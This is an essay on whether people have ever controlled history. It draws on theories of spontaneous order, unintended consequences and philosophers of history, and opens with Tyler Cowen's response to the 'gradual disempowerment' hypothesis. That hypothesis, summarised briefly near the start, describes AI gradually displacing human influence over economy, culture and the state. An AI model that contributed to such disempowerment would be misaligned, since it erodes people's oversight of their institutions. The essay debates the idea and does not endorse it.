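# Did humans ever control history, and does AI change that? Spontaneous order, unintended consequences and added intelligence

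## What would it mean for people to control history?

In February 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He was responding to a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment", the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any AI seizing power. Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but said he was very far from convinced.

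The question of whether people control history is older than AI. Languages, markets, states and technologies have mostly grown out of the actions of many people without anyone choosing the result, and philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about how far anyone steers them. The question is hard partly because "in control" can mean several things, and for some of them the answer is obvious. For example, people control whether a particular bridge gets built, but nobody controlled how English came to sound the way it does. Answering the question usefully requires defining control and specifying who might have had it, over what, and for how long.

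### A test for control

A person or group controls an outcome to the extent that, if they had wanted a different one, they would have got it. Someone who sets the heating to 19 degrees and gets 19 controls the room's temperature if setting it to 22 would have produced 22. If the heating is stuck at 19, they don't control the temperature, even though it is the one they wanted.

In *Capability and Freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) shows why the test must cover wishes a person does not have. He is defending the economist Amartya Sen's account of freedom, but his argument applies to control as well. Suppose a man will stay in prison whatever he prefers. If freedom only required getting what he wants, he could free himself by coming to like his cell. So freedom requires that he would stay if he wanted to stay and leave if he wanted to leave. Pettit also insists that the outcome must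 happen because the man wants it, not by coincidence.

None of this requires the person to do anything at the time. In Sen's example, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they know she would refuse it, although they think she would recover better with it, so her preference still decides what happens. Pettit is stricter, and holds that a person whose preference prevails only while someone more powerful feels kind is not free. The definition of control used here handles such cases through its time span. A courtier may get her way for a month because the king is in a good mood, but have very little control over the next ten years.

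Influence, foresight and liking the result are all easy to mistake for control, and rush-hour traffic shows how each differs from it. Influence means making a difference to an outcome, whether or not anyone intended that difference. A driver who brakes sharply can hold up hundreds of cars behind her, but she did not want a queue and could not have chosen its length or place if she had. A commuter who knows that the road jams at eight has foresight, which lets him leave earlier but does not let him clear the road. If he is delighted to find the road empty on the first day of the school holidays, he merely likes the result, because the road would have been just as empty if he had wanted it full.

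Foresight is different from control, but it is perhaps the easiest of the three to confuse with it, because planning depends on foresight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* has a good example of the difference. A farmer may be able to predict that insects will evolve resistance to a pesticide, but nobody can decide that they won't.

People can get the results they want without causing them, and scholars have studied this as luck. In *Power and Luck*, the sociologists Lukes and Haglund (2005) describe the political philosopher Brian Barry's version. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. Say a resident has a 90 per cent chance of getting the bus route she wants if she stays at home, and a 92 per cent chance if she campaigns. Her luck is 0.90 and her decisiveness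 is 0.02. For Barry, a person has more power the more opposition she can overcome, so her power depends on how decisive she would be if other people's preferences turned against her. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, this makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

Barry's distinction matters a good deal for Cowen's question, because most people could grow richer and healthier over a century, and be glad of it, while controlling very little of what happened.

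Lukes and Haglund think that talk of luck can also hide control. They disagree with the political scientist Keith Dowding, who calls capitalists "systematically lucky" because governments that face elections avoid harming business, so business owners get much of what they want without having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that politicians behave this way because of what business owners do in the ordinary course of investing and lobbying, and that a match between interests and outcomes that recurs year after year is nothing like winning a lottery. The counterfactual test can settle particular cases because it does not depend on whether anyone tried to influence policy. Business owners had control, even if they did nothing, if policy would have followed their wishes had those wishes been different, and they were lucky if policy would have stayed the same.

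A harder problem they raise is that powerful people can shape what others want, for instance through the media. A population that has learned to want what it gets is like the contented prisoner, and asking people whether they are satisfied will not detect this.

### Who, over what, and for how long

A person can have nearly complete control over one thing and none over another. Most of the cases below were chosen because they are uncontroversial.

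| Who | Outcome | Time span | Control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family with an architect | The layout of their new house | Two years | Nearly full: a different wish gives a different house |
| The same family | House prices in their town | Ten years | Almost none, though their purchase has a tiny influence |
| A health ministry | The share of children who get a vaccine | Five years | A good deal, within limits that parents and supplies set |
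| A government | The legal maximum price of bread | One month | Nearly full |
| The same government | How much bread the shops have at that price | One year | Much less, since bakers decide how much to bake |
| One speaker of English | The vocabulary of English | A century | Almost none |

People tend to have less control over an outcome when it depends on more people with purposes of their own, and when those people have more time to respond. But a vaccination campaign may reach millions of people and still go roughly as planned because, unlike the development of a whole society, it has one measurable goal and an organisation behind it.

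Cowen raised the last case, humanity as a whole over centuries. The test is hard to apply here because humanity has no procedure for settling what it wants. Adding up individual wishes only partly solves this. If most people had wanted to live without cars, there would surely be fewer cars, so in a sense the wishes of the many do govern the outcome. But the test is whether the outcome moves *in the way they wanted*, and adding up wishes does not guarantee that. For example, everyone stuck in traffic at eight o'clock wants the road clear, but their individual decisions to drive cause the jam.

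People have better prospects of controlling a single state. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) argues that people control their state to the extent that they have an individualized, unconditioned and efficacious influence over it, and that this influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Roughly, each citizen has a share in the influence, it doesn't depend on anyone else's goodwill, and it works. This standard is demanding but intelligible, and it can be met to varying degrees. Humanity as a whole has no comparable say over where it is going.

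People disagree about how far national control reaches. Lukes and Haglund point out that Scandinavian countries with Social Democratic histories have a different distribution of income and welfare from other capitalist countries facing the same international competition. They conclude that the distribution of power is a political choice. The comparison is better evidence of influence than of control. It suggests that politics made a difference over several decades, but to show control, someone would also have to show that the same voters would have got something else if they had wanted it.

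### Action without design

Anyone who controlled history would have to control a great many lasting patterns of behaviour. Some, such as firms and armies, are made orders, which means that someone designed them for a purpose. Others, such as languages and price systems, are spontaneous orders, which means that they result from many people's actions but nobody designed them.

The best-known description of how institutions arise without design dates from 1767, when the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* that nations stumble upon institutions which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Ferguson supposed that the first man to claim a field for himself and his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law, and that the first to follow a leader did not see that he was setting an example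 of permanent subordination. He also argued that plans for a whole society fail because whoever makes schemes for others is opposed by everyone who makes schemes for himself. Adam Smith later made a similar point, writing that the planner imagines he can move people like pieces on a chessboard and forgets that each piece has a principle of motion of its own.

Ferguson was therefore suspicious of stories about great founders. He thought that Romulus and Lycurgus, the legendary lawgivers of Rome and Sparta, had probably led people who were already inclined towards the institutions they were said to have founded, and that later generations credited them with practices already in use. This is conjecture, as are the stories of the first field and the first leader. He also went too far when he wrote that "No constitution is formed by concert", since the delegates at Philadelphia met and drafted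 one twenty years later.

In *Spontaneous Order*, a paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, Elaine Sternberg (2025) accepts that the phrase is strictly true but warns that it misleads when read loosely, because it does not separate an order from its parts. The parts are human actions, which people do intend. A trader means to sell his fish at a good price, but nobody intends the pattern that all the buying and selling produces.

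Sternberg uses the committee as an example of how Ferguson's formula can be read loosely. A committee's report is often a compromise that no member planned or particularly wanted, so it seems to be a result of human action and not of human design. But the members had a common task, and an agreed procedure determined the official outcome, so somebody coordinated it. Sternberg defines spontaneous order by the absence of a coordinator, and she proposes replacing Ferguson's formula with "the unintended coordination of intentional action".

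Sternberg applies the same test to a harder case, the serialised novels of the nineteenth century. The literary critic Paul Cantor had argued that these were spontaneous orders, since novelists changed their plots in response to readers and no single mind controlled a book from start to finish. Sternberg replies that each novel was still a made order, because someone decided what went into each instalment. The genre, however, is a spontaneous order, because no author set out to establish it for others to use and no authority can rule on what counts as a novel. This seems right, and it shows how much the classification depends on exactly which outcome is being classified.

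Spontaneous orders are only one kind of unintended consequence. An unintended consequence is any result of an action, good or bad, that the people acting did not aim at. In an earlier version of her essay, for Econlib, Sternberg notes that not all such consequences are orderly. A crowd that rushes for one exit and blocks it produces a result nobody wanted, but no lasting pattern. Unintended consequences can also be foreseen. A council that closes a street to traffic may know that the next street will fill up.

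### Cosmos and taxis

The economist Friedrich Hayek did the most to turn Ferguson's remark into a theory. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982; first volume 1973), Hayek uses the classical Greek word *taxis* for a made order, such as an order of battle, and *kosmos*, or cosmos, which originally meant a right order in a state or a community, for a grown one.

Hayek complains that people expect every order to have the properties of a taxis, or made order. A taxis can be only as complex as its maker can survey, is usually visible, and serves, or once served, its maker's purpose. A cosmos need not have any of these properties. It can reach any degree of complexity, and it can persist while all the individuals in it change. It may consist of relations that people cannot see and have to reconstruct in their minds, such as the relation between prices and costs. It has no purpose, although it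 may be very useful to the people in it, who have purposes of their own.

Hayek's view of control is less bleak than Cowen's question might suggest. His earlier essay, *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964), compares a social order to a crystal. No one could build a crystal by putting each molecule in its place, but a chemist can create the conditions in which one will form. The chemist cannot determine where a given molecule ends up, or even the size and position of the crystals. Similarly, the general shape that iron filings form over a magnet is predictable, but the detail depends on the weight and roughness of each filing. Relying on spontaneous order therefore lets people produce arrangements far more complex than anyone could assemble, but reduces their control to the general character of the result.

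In a society, the equivalent of the chemist's conditions is rules, especially legal rules, which people can deliberately change. Hayek allows that an order could be spontaneous even if someone designed all the rules it rests on, because its content would still depend on circumstances the designer could not know. For example, a legislature can write all of contract law without deciding who will trade with whom.

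Made and grown orders are mixed together everywhere. In Hayek's terms, families, farms, firms and governments are organisations, and the wider society that connects them is a cosmos, or grown order. Critics have doubted the distinction because of this mixture. *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (Cato Unbound, 2009), by the historian of economics Bruce Caldwell, reports the lawyer Timothy Sandefur's objection that all spontaneous orders contain constructed elements, so the difference between the two kinds is a matter of viewpoint, not principle. Caldwell thinks Sandefur could have strengthened his case by citing Hayek's early writings, in which Hayek wrote of planning the general systems of rules under which individuals act.

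Sandefur is right that whether an order counts as made or spontaneous depends on where one looks, since a car company is a made order within an industry that is not. This weakens the distinction less than it seems to, because control also means little until someone names the outcome and the scale. Once those are fixed, whether anyone coordinated that outcome is usually a question of fact. Some cases will fall in between, such as a city that grew for centuries before it acquired a planning department. For those, it is probably best to ask which features the planners settled and which already existed.

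Cowen's question can now be divided into two. The first is whether any person, government or larger group has ever controlled the shape of a society, rather than influencing it, foreseeing it or being content with it. The second is whether undesigned orders behave differently when their members, human or machine, become more intelligent. Even if the answer to the first is "never", the second remains open. A market that nobody has ever controlled still depends on what its traders notice and how they respond, and more intelligent traders might notice different things.

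## How does order arise that nobody designed, and when does it do harm?

Undesigned orders form mainly in two ways. In mutual adjustment, each person responds to their circumstances and so changes the circumstances of others. In selection, some practices survive and spread while others disappear. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1994), calling the two equilibrium processes and filtering processes. Many institutions need both processes, and neither guarantees that people will like the result.

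### Adjusting to a price

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) poses the knowledge problem, which is how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. Much of this knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Millions of people each hold a little of it, and some of it arises only as they act. Hayek thought that prices solve much of this problem, and he used tin as his example.

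Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, less tin is left for everyone else and its price rises, say from £20 to £25 a kilo. A canner who can replace a kilo of tin with £22 worth of aluminium switches, while a solder maker whose best substitute would cost £40 keeps buying tin. Neither needs to know why tin became scarce. The canner's switch slightly raises the price of aluminium, and aluminium users then make the same kind of calculation. The adjustment thus spreads to the substitutes for tin, to their substitutes, and to everything made of tin.

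As a result, tens of thousands of people use less tin, although perhaps only a handful know the cause and nobody has given an order. Hayek called this a "marvel", a word he said he chose to shock readers out of their complacency. He thought only that people move in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly.

His example leaves out one limit. A price reflects what people are willing to pay, which depends on what they own as well as on what they need. If a collector of toy soldiers can afford the tin and a hospital can't, the collector gets it. (Whether a computer could do the work of prices better is a separate dispute.)

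### How a good becomes money

Hayek's tin example assumes that money already exists. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), the Viennese economist Carl Menger asks why people began to exchange useful goods for small metal discs. Plato, Aristotle and the Roman jurists had attributed money to law or agreement. Menger objects that people would have remembered such a momentous decision, especially since they would have had to make it in many places, and he knew of no reliable record of one.

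Menger's own account starts with barter. Say A wants something that B has, B wants something that C has, and C wants something that A has. All three would gain from a swap, but no two can strike a deal. They can get around this because some goods are easier to resell at a decent price than others, a property Menger calls saleableness. Someone who has to sell astronomical instruments today may lose a great deal, while a corn seller will lose very little. So a trader with a telescope does well to accept corn even if he has no use for it, because the people who have what he wants are more likely to take corn than a telescope.

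Only a few sharp traders see this at first, but others see them prosper and copy them. Each new person who accepts corn makes it easier to resell, which gives the next person a stronger reason to accept it. Menger thinks the precious metals eventually prevailed because they are durable, divisible, easy to carry for their value and wanted almost everywhere. In his account, states later perfected the money traders had already created by stamping coins and fixing legal standards.

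### Copying what works

Menger's later adopters only have to see who is doing well; they don't have to understand saleableness. Selection can also spread practices that nobody understands. Suppose a few families in a valley plant beans among their maize because their grandparents did. Bacteria on the roots of the beans add nitrogen to the soil, so these families tend to have better harvests, and their neighbours copy them. After a few generations everyone in the valley plants this way, without knowing about the nitrogen.

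Selection doesn't require copying. If firms that sell below cost go bankrupt, the survivors will be those that sell above cost, whether or not their managers thought about it.

Hayek believed that much of civilisation grew up without anyone designing it. In his 1945 essay he writes that people constantly use symbols and rules they don't understand, and so benefit from knowledge they don't individually have. He thought people had stumbled on the price system in the same way. He argued that modern life took the form it did because people happened to find prices, and that without them a quite different civilisation might have developed. He denied that finding prices this way made them the system best suited to modern life.

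But people who copy without understanding can't tell which part of a practice makes it succeed, so they may copy a farmer's prayers along with his beans. They may also copy practices that benefit one person only by harming a neighbour. A farmer who takes more than his share of the irrigation water gets a better harvest, so others may imitate him. Wilson and Gowdy (2014), in *Human ultrasociality and the invisible hand*, argue from evolutionary theory that self-interest does not robustly benefit the common good, because behaviour that helps a group seldom gives an individual an advantage over other members of the group. Competition between societies may, however, favour behaviour that helps the group.

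### What makes an invisible-hand explanation good?

Nozick calls accounts like Menger's "invisible-hand explanations," after Adam Smith's phrase. They explain how a pattern that looks designed arose without a designer. Hidden-hand explanations, such as conspiracy theories, instead explain events that look accidental as the result of a plan.

In 1978 the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit set out three conditions for a good invisible-hand explanation, which the anthropologist Lee Cronk summarises in *Spontaneous Order Analysis and Anthropology* (1988). The explanation must start only from individuals' aims, beliefs and actions in their circumstances. It must sound like the ordinary course of events, without depending on freak luck or genius. None of the participants can have the overall pattern in mind. Menger's story does well on all three, since nobody in it is cleverer than a good market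 trader.

Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, thinks an explanation should not only sound normal but also identify what drives each stage into the next. He thinks the ban on foresight is too strict, because traders might foresee the price of beets, and even try to push it there, without having any power to move it. An invisible-hand explanation fails only if some person or group foresaw the outcome, tried to bring it about and had the power to do so. This seems right, and it fits the difference between foreseeing an outcome and controlling it.

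A story can meet all these conditions and still be false, because it shows only how a pattern *could* have arisen. We need historical evidence to show that it did arise that way, and the evidence for Menger's account is mixed.

Cronk's best case comes from the island of Bougainville in the Solomons. In about 1908 the Buin people there used shell money to obtain wives and allies and to pay compensation for killings, but they traded mostly by barter. When the same ethnographer returned in 1934, they routinely exchanged many kinds of goods for shells. In 1938 the neighbouring Siuai preferred shells for almost all transactions and said that barter had once been common. Cronk concludes that Menger's process is plausible, but admits that the picture is incomplete. The shells were a means of payment before they became a means of trade, so the case shows the later part of Menger's process better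 than the beginning. The island was also under colonial rule throughout, which may have encouraged trade in other ways.

The anthropologist David Graeber disputed the starting point of Menger's account, arguing that people dealt in credit long before they had coins. A 2012 reply on Econlib argues that this does not undermine Menger at all, since it only replaces barter on the spot with barter on credit. But if A can take what he needs from B today and owe him a favour, the three-way problem that money was supposed to solve becomes much less pressing. Traders might still have come to prefer the most saleable goods, particularly when dealing with strangers who wouldn't give credit, but this would be a narrower account than Menger's.

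A further, theoretical objection comes from *Invisible Hand Processes and the Theory of Money*, which argues that money is not necessarily more efficient than barter. It also argues that, under standard assumptions, using money is not a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever other people do. Menger had claimed that the first traders to accept saleable goods gained from it even before anyone else treated those goods as money. His claim is most convincing for goods like corn, which many people want to eat, and much less so for a token that is worth accepting only if others will accept it too.

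### A divided street

In 1969, the economist Thomas Schelling published a model that shows how mutual adjustment can separate people far more sharply than any of them asked for. In the version Curren describes, 35 black and 35 white households live along a street in random order. Each household looks at nine houses, its own and the four on either side, and is content as long as its own colour is not in the minority. For most households, this means at least four of their eight neighbours must be the same colour as them. Any discontented household moves to the nearest place where it would be content.

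With this preference, everyone would be content if black and white households alternated along the whole street. But in a random order, some households have only two or three neighbours like themselves, so they move. Their departure can leave a neighbour who had exactly four with three, and that neighbour then wants to move too. After only two rounds of moves, everyone is content and the street has divided into six blocks, each all black or all white.

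The blocks average just under twelve households. In a block of twelve in the middle of the street, the household at each end has four neighbours of its own kind out of eight, which is all it wanted. The four households in the centre have eight out of eight, and the average for the block is more than six.

Nobody in the model minds this result. It does harm if people would have preferred a mixed street, or if separation leads to worse schools for some of them, and no household considered either when it moved. The model can't show that mild preferences divided any actual city. Laws, lenders and landlords can separate people on purpose and produce much the same pattern, so telling these causes apart requires evidence about why people live where they do.

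### A new road that slows everyone down

Braess's paradox is a purer case of harm because everyone ends up worse off by their own standards.

Say 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning. They can go through town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it, and the road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road, but with the wide one first. The drivers split evenly, because if one route were quicker, some of them would switch to it. With 2,000 drivers on each route, the narrow road takes 20 minutes and the whole trip takes 65.

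Now the council opens a link from A to B that is so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can take the narrow road to A, cross the link and take the other narrow road to End. The first person to try it gets to work in about 40 minutes, and others soon follow.

| Drivers using the link | Minutes using the link | Minutes on an old route | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 40 | 65 | 65 |
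| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| All 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The link is quicker than the alternatives no matter how many people use it, so eventually everybody does. Both narrow roads then carry all 4,000 drivers and take 40 minutes each, and the trip takes 80 minutes instead of 65. Going back to an old route would take 85 minutes, so no driver gains by switching.

None of the drivers has made a mistake, but each ignores the delay they cause to others. The last driver to switch to the link saves himself five minutes, but he makes a narrow road one hundredth of a minute slower for 3,999 other people, which delays them by about 40 minutes in total. The council could fix this by closing the link. A toll that drivers find as unpleasant as an extra 22.5 minutes on the road would work slightly better. About 500 drivers would pay it, and the average trip would take a little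 less time than before the link existed.

### When buyers read too much into a price

Prices can themselves cause harm, although a defender of markets might blame Braess's paradox on the lack of a price for road space. Writing for VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, the economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept Hayek's account of prices as messages. But if prices carry information, traders have a reason to bet on that information, and this can destabilise the market.

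A speculator sees the price of tin rise and infers that somebody knows about a shortage, so he buys tin and stores it. His purchase raises the price further. Other traders take this as more evidence of a shortage, and they buy too. Each of them is behaving sensibly given what they can see, but the price may end up far from what supply and demand would justify. If they bought with borrowed money, a small piece of bad news can force many of them to sell at once, and the price will collapse.

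Hayek thought it significant that the canner doesn't need to know why tin has become more expensive. But the reason matters a good deal when the cause is hoarding, because the canner can't tell hoarding from a mine closure and may refit his factory needlessly. Bowles, Kirman and Sethi argue that Hayek implicitly assumed that the search for profit would stabilize the market on average. They conclude that his support for free-market policies does not follow from his economics.

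Liberty Matters' *Defeating Hayek* (2017) replies that this argument commits the nirvana fallacy by faulting markets for being imperfect. On this reading, Hayek claimed only that markets usually do better than the alternatives, so a critic would have to show that other institutions have fewer crises and that politicians are more likely than traders to design rules that prevent them. That demand is fair, but the claim that markets usually do better also needs evidence. *Defeating Hayek* also concedes the narrower point that Hayek's theory of how markets work does not necessarily lead to laissez-faire.

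### Did someone plan the free market?

The economic historian Karl Polanyi questioned whether the market was a spontaneous order. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he wrote that "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not." He had in mind nineteenth-century England, where Parliament did a great deal to create a national labour market. The Poor Law of 1834, for example, set out to end relief for able-bodied people outside the workhouse, which left them little choice but to sell their labour. Polanyi thought the restrictions on the market that followed, such as factory laws, arose spontaneously. People of very different politics introduced them in one country after another, in response to particular harms and without a common plan.

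Nozick, by contrast, thinks that "the market" in the West arose bit by bit, largely by invisible-hand processes, as people extended particular markets for their own reasons. Both accounts may be partly right, since towns had markets for centuries before any parliament tried to create a national one.

A follower of Hayek can accept Polanyi's history and still hold, as Hayek did, that an order may be spontaneous even if its rules are designed. Parliament could push people into the labour market, but it didn't decide which weaver would work for which mill or at what wage. Nozick makes a similar point about countries that set up markets on purpose. The existence of such a market has no invisible-hand explanation, but the prices that form in it do.

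This reply is sound but incomplete. Nozick also asks what to say when people set up a market to produce a certain overall pattern and it does. He imagines institutions whose pattern is invisible to the people inside them "but not to its designers". If Parliament wanted a large class of people who had to work for wages, and a different law would have produced something else, then it had some control over that outcome, even though it set none of the wages. Polanyi's argument still holds for the broad features that lawmakers aimed at, and Hayek's holds for the details.

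### What "spontaneous" says about whether an order is good

Calling an order spontaneous only describes how it arose. Nozick says that the notion of an invisible-hand explanation is "descriptive, not normative", and that conscious intervention might do better than some of the processes it describes. Menger took a similar view, although defenders of undesigned institutions often cite him. According to Cronk, Menger thought that common law had often harmed the common good and that legislation had just as often improved it.

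If an order is spontaneous, that is some reason to be cautious about replacing it. A price for tin reflects facts that thousands of people know and no official does, and abolishing the price would lose them. But nothing comparable is lost when a council closes Braess's link. One useful test is whether people pay for the losses they impose on others. The tin buyer roughly does, because he pays what the next buyer would have paid, while the driver pays nothing for 40 minutes of other people's time. The test is incomplete, though, because speculators pay full price for the tin they hoard and can still destabilise the market.

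Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, argues that the conservative use of the invisible hand against social planners comes from failing to distinguish its two models, the aggregative and the evolutionary. The aggregative model shows how many separate actions added up to a pattern nobody planned, but not that the pattern has proved its worth. A traffic jam is as undesigned as the common law. The evolutionary model explains why an institution has lasted, but whether its survival counts in its favor depends on what it was selected for. *The Evolution of the Market* points out that evolution selects whatever is good at replicating itself, and that this is not an adequate reason to leave the result alone. For example, a custom may have lasted because it fed people well or because it kept one family in power.

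## What have philosophers and historians said about who makes history?

Some of the most ambitious theorists of history accept that nobody designs the result but hold that it still serves a purpose. In their theories, people who pursue their private aims unknowingly carry out a larger plan.

### A plan without human planners

In *The New Science* (1744), the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico argues that ferocity, avarice and ambition would destroy humankind if left alone. But lawgivers turn these vices into armies, markets and courts, which give states their strength, wealth and wisdom. Since people care mainly about their own advantage, he concludes that divine providence must have arranged this. He describes history as a series of orders that arise without human planning and often against people's intentions. In one of his examples, Roman patricians treated the plebeians harshly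 to protect their own privileges, which provoked the struggle that ended those privileges.

Vico's examples are good, but he reaches his conclusion by considering only two alternatives to providence. He rejects blind chance, which he attributes to the Epicureans, and an unbreakable chain of causes, which he attributes to the Stoics. He doesn't consider that self-interested people might adjust to one another, as Menger's traders did when they settled on money. He also challenges the reader to think of any way society could have been better arranged, but the council in Braess's paradox finds one when it closes the link road.

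Vico also argues that people can know history with great certainty because people made it, just as a geometer knows the figures he constructs. His own examples fit this comparison poorly, because the patricians, unlike a geometer, didn't know what they were bringing about. A historian may understand their fear because she has been afraid too, but that fear explains only why they acted as they did, not why their actions had the results they had.

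Hegel, lecturing in Berlin in the 1820s, thought the larger plan of history was the growth of the consciousness of freedom. In his account, the peoples of the ancient East knew that one person, the despot, was free; the Greeks and Romans knew that some people were; and the Christian nations of northern Europe came to know that everyone is. He thought individuals advance this plan by pursuing their own passions. Caesar fought to protect his position and his safety, and in doing so gave Rome the one-man rule that, according to Hegel, its history required. Hegel called this the "cunning of reason", because reason achieves its ends through people's passions while the people themselves suffer the harm.

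Hegel compared history to building a house. The builder uses fire to melt the iron and wind to feed the fire, and the finished house keeps out both. But a house has a builder, who wanted it and could have built a different one, and Hegel needs to show that history has something like a builder.

Hegel's cunning of reason may add little to an account of Caesar's motives and their consequences, because it could also explain the opposite outcome. If Caesar had lost the civil war, Hegel could have said that Rome was not yet ready for one-man rule. Leo Tolstoy gives an example of this kind of explanation in *War and Peace* (1869). A peasant who says that the devil moves a locomotive can't be refuted unless someone first proves to him that there is no devil.

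Hegel's theory is more convincing when it implies something that Caesar's motives don't, such as that one-man rule would have come to Rome without him. Hegel had some evidence for this, since Caesar's assassins killed him in 44 BC to save the republic, yet within twenty years Rome had an emperor, Augustus. Hegel took the repetition as a sign that the change was no accident. But Augustus was Caesar's adopted son and began with Caesar's name and the loyalty of many of Caesar's soldiers, so the second case is not independent of the first. Even if one-man rule was bound to come, this would show only that Rome's circumstances favoured it, not that reason guided history towards it.

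### Conditions nobody chose

In December 1851 Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, the elected president of France and a nephew of Napoleon, seized power in a coup. Karl Marx, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), used the episode to argue that people "make their own history" but not just as they like. They act in circumstances they inherit, including the traditions of earlier generations. Many French peasants supported Louis-Napoleon because they revered Napoleon, which let him exploit a family name whose appeal he could not have created himself.

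Marx later criticised Victor Hugo for treating Louis Bonaparte's coup as the act of one man, which made Bonaparte seem great. He also criticised the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon for treating it as the result of earlier developments, which came close to excusing Bonaparte.

Marx's sentence rules out very little by itself, because everyone accepts that even a leader as powerful as Napoleon didn't choose the century he lived in. It becomes more informative when a historian specifies how much choice the circumstances left. The French constitution barred President Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte from a second consecutive term, and in July 1851 the Assembly fell short of the votes needed to change it. He could still retire or try to stay in power illegally. Archival evidence can support or undermine the claim that a coup by any other politician would have failed, or that his would have succeeded under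 any president.

### Can wills be added up like forces?

In an 1890 letter to Joseph Bloch, Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels complained that younger Marxists treated economic life as the only force in history, when the theory held only that it was ultimately decisive. He thought it would be pedantic to claim that Brandenburg, among all the small states of northern Germany, became a great power through economic necessity, and ridiculous to explain the consonants of High German that way.

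He then explained how history can follow laws even though everyone acts on purpose. Many individual wills conflict, like forces pulling on an object in different directions, and "what emerges is something that no one willed". But each of these wills contributes to the result.

The comparison comes from elementary mechanics. If one person pulls a sledge north with a force of 3 and another pulls it east with a force of 4, the combined pull has a force of 5 and points roughly north-east. Both people helped to produce that direction, though neither wanted it.

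This image describes compromise well, but it fails as a general account of how actions combine. If everyone pulls the sledge north, it goes north, because forces that all point one way can't add up to a force in the opposite direction. Yet in Braess's paradox, every driver wants a shorter trip, and a new road link makes every trip longer.

Engels could reply that we should add up the effects of people's actions, not their wishes. But the effect of an action often depends on what other people are doing, whereas the size of a force in mechanics doesn't depend on who else is pulling. The last driver to start using the link delays other people about twice as much in total as the first, although both do the same thing. To work out the total effect, one therefore has to know how drivers respond to one another as well as what each of them wants.

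Engels also says that the economic movement finally asserts itself through an "endless host of accidents". Adding up forces doesn't guarantee that the economic movement will prevail, but it can if the accidents cancel out. Suppose 10,000 people each push a cart one step forwards or backwards, and economic circumstances give each person a 52.5 per cent chance of pushing forwards. On average, the cart moves 500 steps forwards. If everyone decides independently, chance typically shifts this by only about 100 steps, so the cart almost always ends up ahead of where it started.

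Now suppose the same people belong to 100 groups of 100, and everyone in a group copies its leader. The cart still moves forwards by 500 steps on average, but chance now typically shifts the result by about 1,000 steps either way. The cart will often end up behind where it started, although the economic pressure is as strong as before. So whether underlying pressures prevail depends a good deal on how much people follow leaders.

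### Great men and their causes

Thomas Carlyle attributed history to great men and people's readiness to follow them. He opened his *Lectures on Heroes* in May 1840 with the claim that universal history "is at bottom the History of the Great Men who have worked here". He discussed gods, prophets and poets as well as rulers, and ended with Cromwell and Napoleon. He anticipated the objection that great men are products of their time, and replied that they had often been needed but had not appeared. He compared ordinary ages to dry fuel and the great man to the lightning that ignites it.

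The English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in *The Study of Sociology* (1873) that a society must produce a great man before he can remake it. James Watt could not have built his steam engine in a tribe that knew nothing of iron, or even in England before there were lathes.

Spencer is surely right about Watt, but this doesn't show that great men make little difference. Lightning has causes too, and it can still determine whether a forest burns. Spencer himself granted that a great man may be the immediate cause of large changes. In 1880 the American philosopher William James developed this point by comparing great men to the variations in Darwin's theory. He argued that a society doesn't produce a particular genius on demand, but it determines whether that genius thrives or is ignored, and if he thrives, he changes the society.

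### Do commanders command?

Tolstoy went further than Spencer and denied that leaders' orders cause events at all. In the second epilogue of *War and Peace*, he describes men hauling a log, each with an opinion about where it should go. Wherever it ends up, one of them will probably have suggested that spot beforehand, and afterwards it looks as if he gave the order. Tolstoy argues that rulers and ministers similarly express so many wishes that some are bound to match what happens, and people forget the rest. He compares leaders to the wave a ship pushes ahead of it, which seems to the passengers to lead the way.

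He adds that no command covers a whole series of events. Each order can be carried out only if earlier ones have made it possible, so nobody could have ordered the invasion of Russia as a whole.

This is a warning about selective memory. If ten men moving a log each shout a different direction, one of them will be right by luck. But if the same man is right nine days out of ten, luck is a poor explanation. Either the others follow him, or he is good at guessing where they are already going. To find out which, one could have him choose his direction by drawing lots. If the log still goes where he says, the others are following him.

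Earlier in the novel, Tolstoy gives Napoleon's refusal to withdraw his troops the same weight as one corporal's willingness to serve. He points out that there could have been no war if a thousand corporals and soldiers had also refused. Both men were causes of the war, since it needed an emperor to give the order and soldiers to obey it. But only Napoleon had much control over whether it happened, because he alone might have prevented the invasion by changing his mind, while one corporal's refusal would have changed nothing.

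Tolstoy has a better argument against historians who explain a leader's power by listing the influential people around him. He argues that the conversations of Talleyrand, Chateaubriand and Madame de Staël cannot explain why millions of French people submitted to the restored Bourbon kings. If the causes must add up to the result, these historians have left most of them out. A good account of Napoleon's power must also explain why the corporals obeyed. Each may have obeyed because he expected the others to, in which case an order matters because everybody hears it at once.

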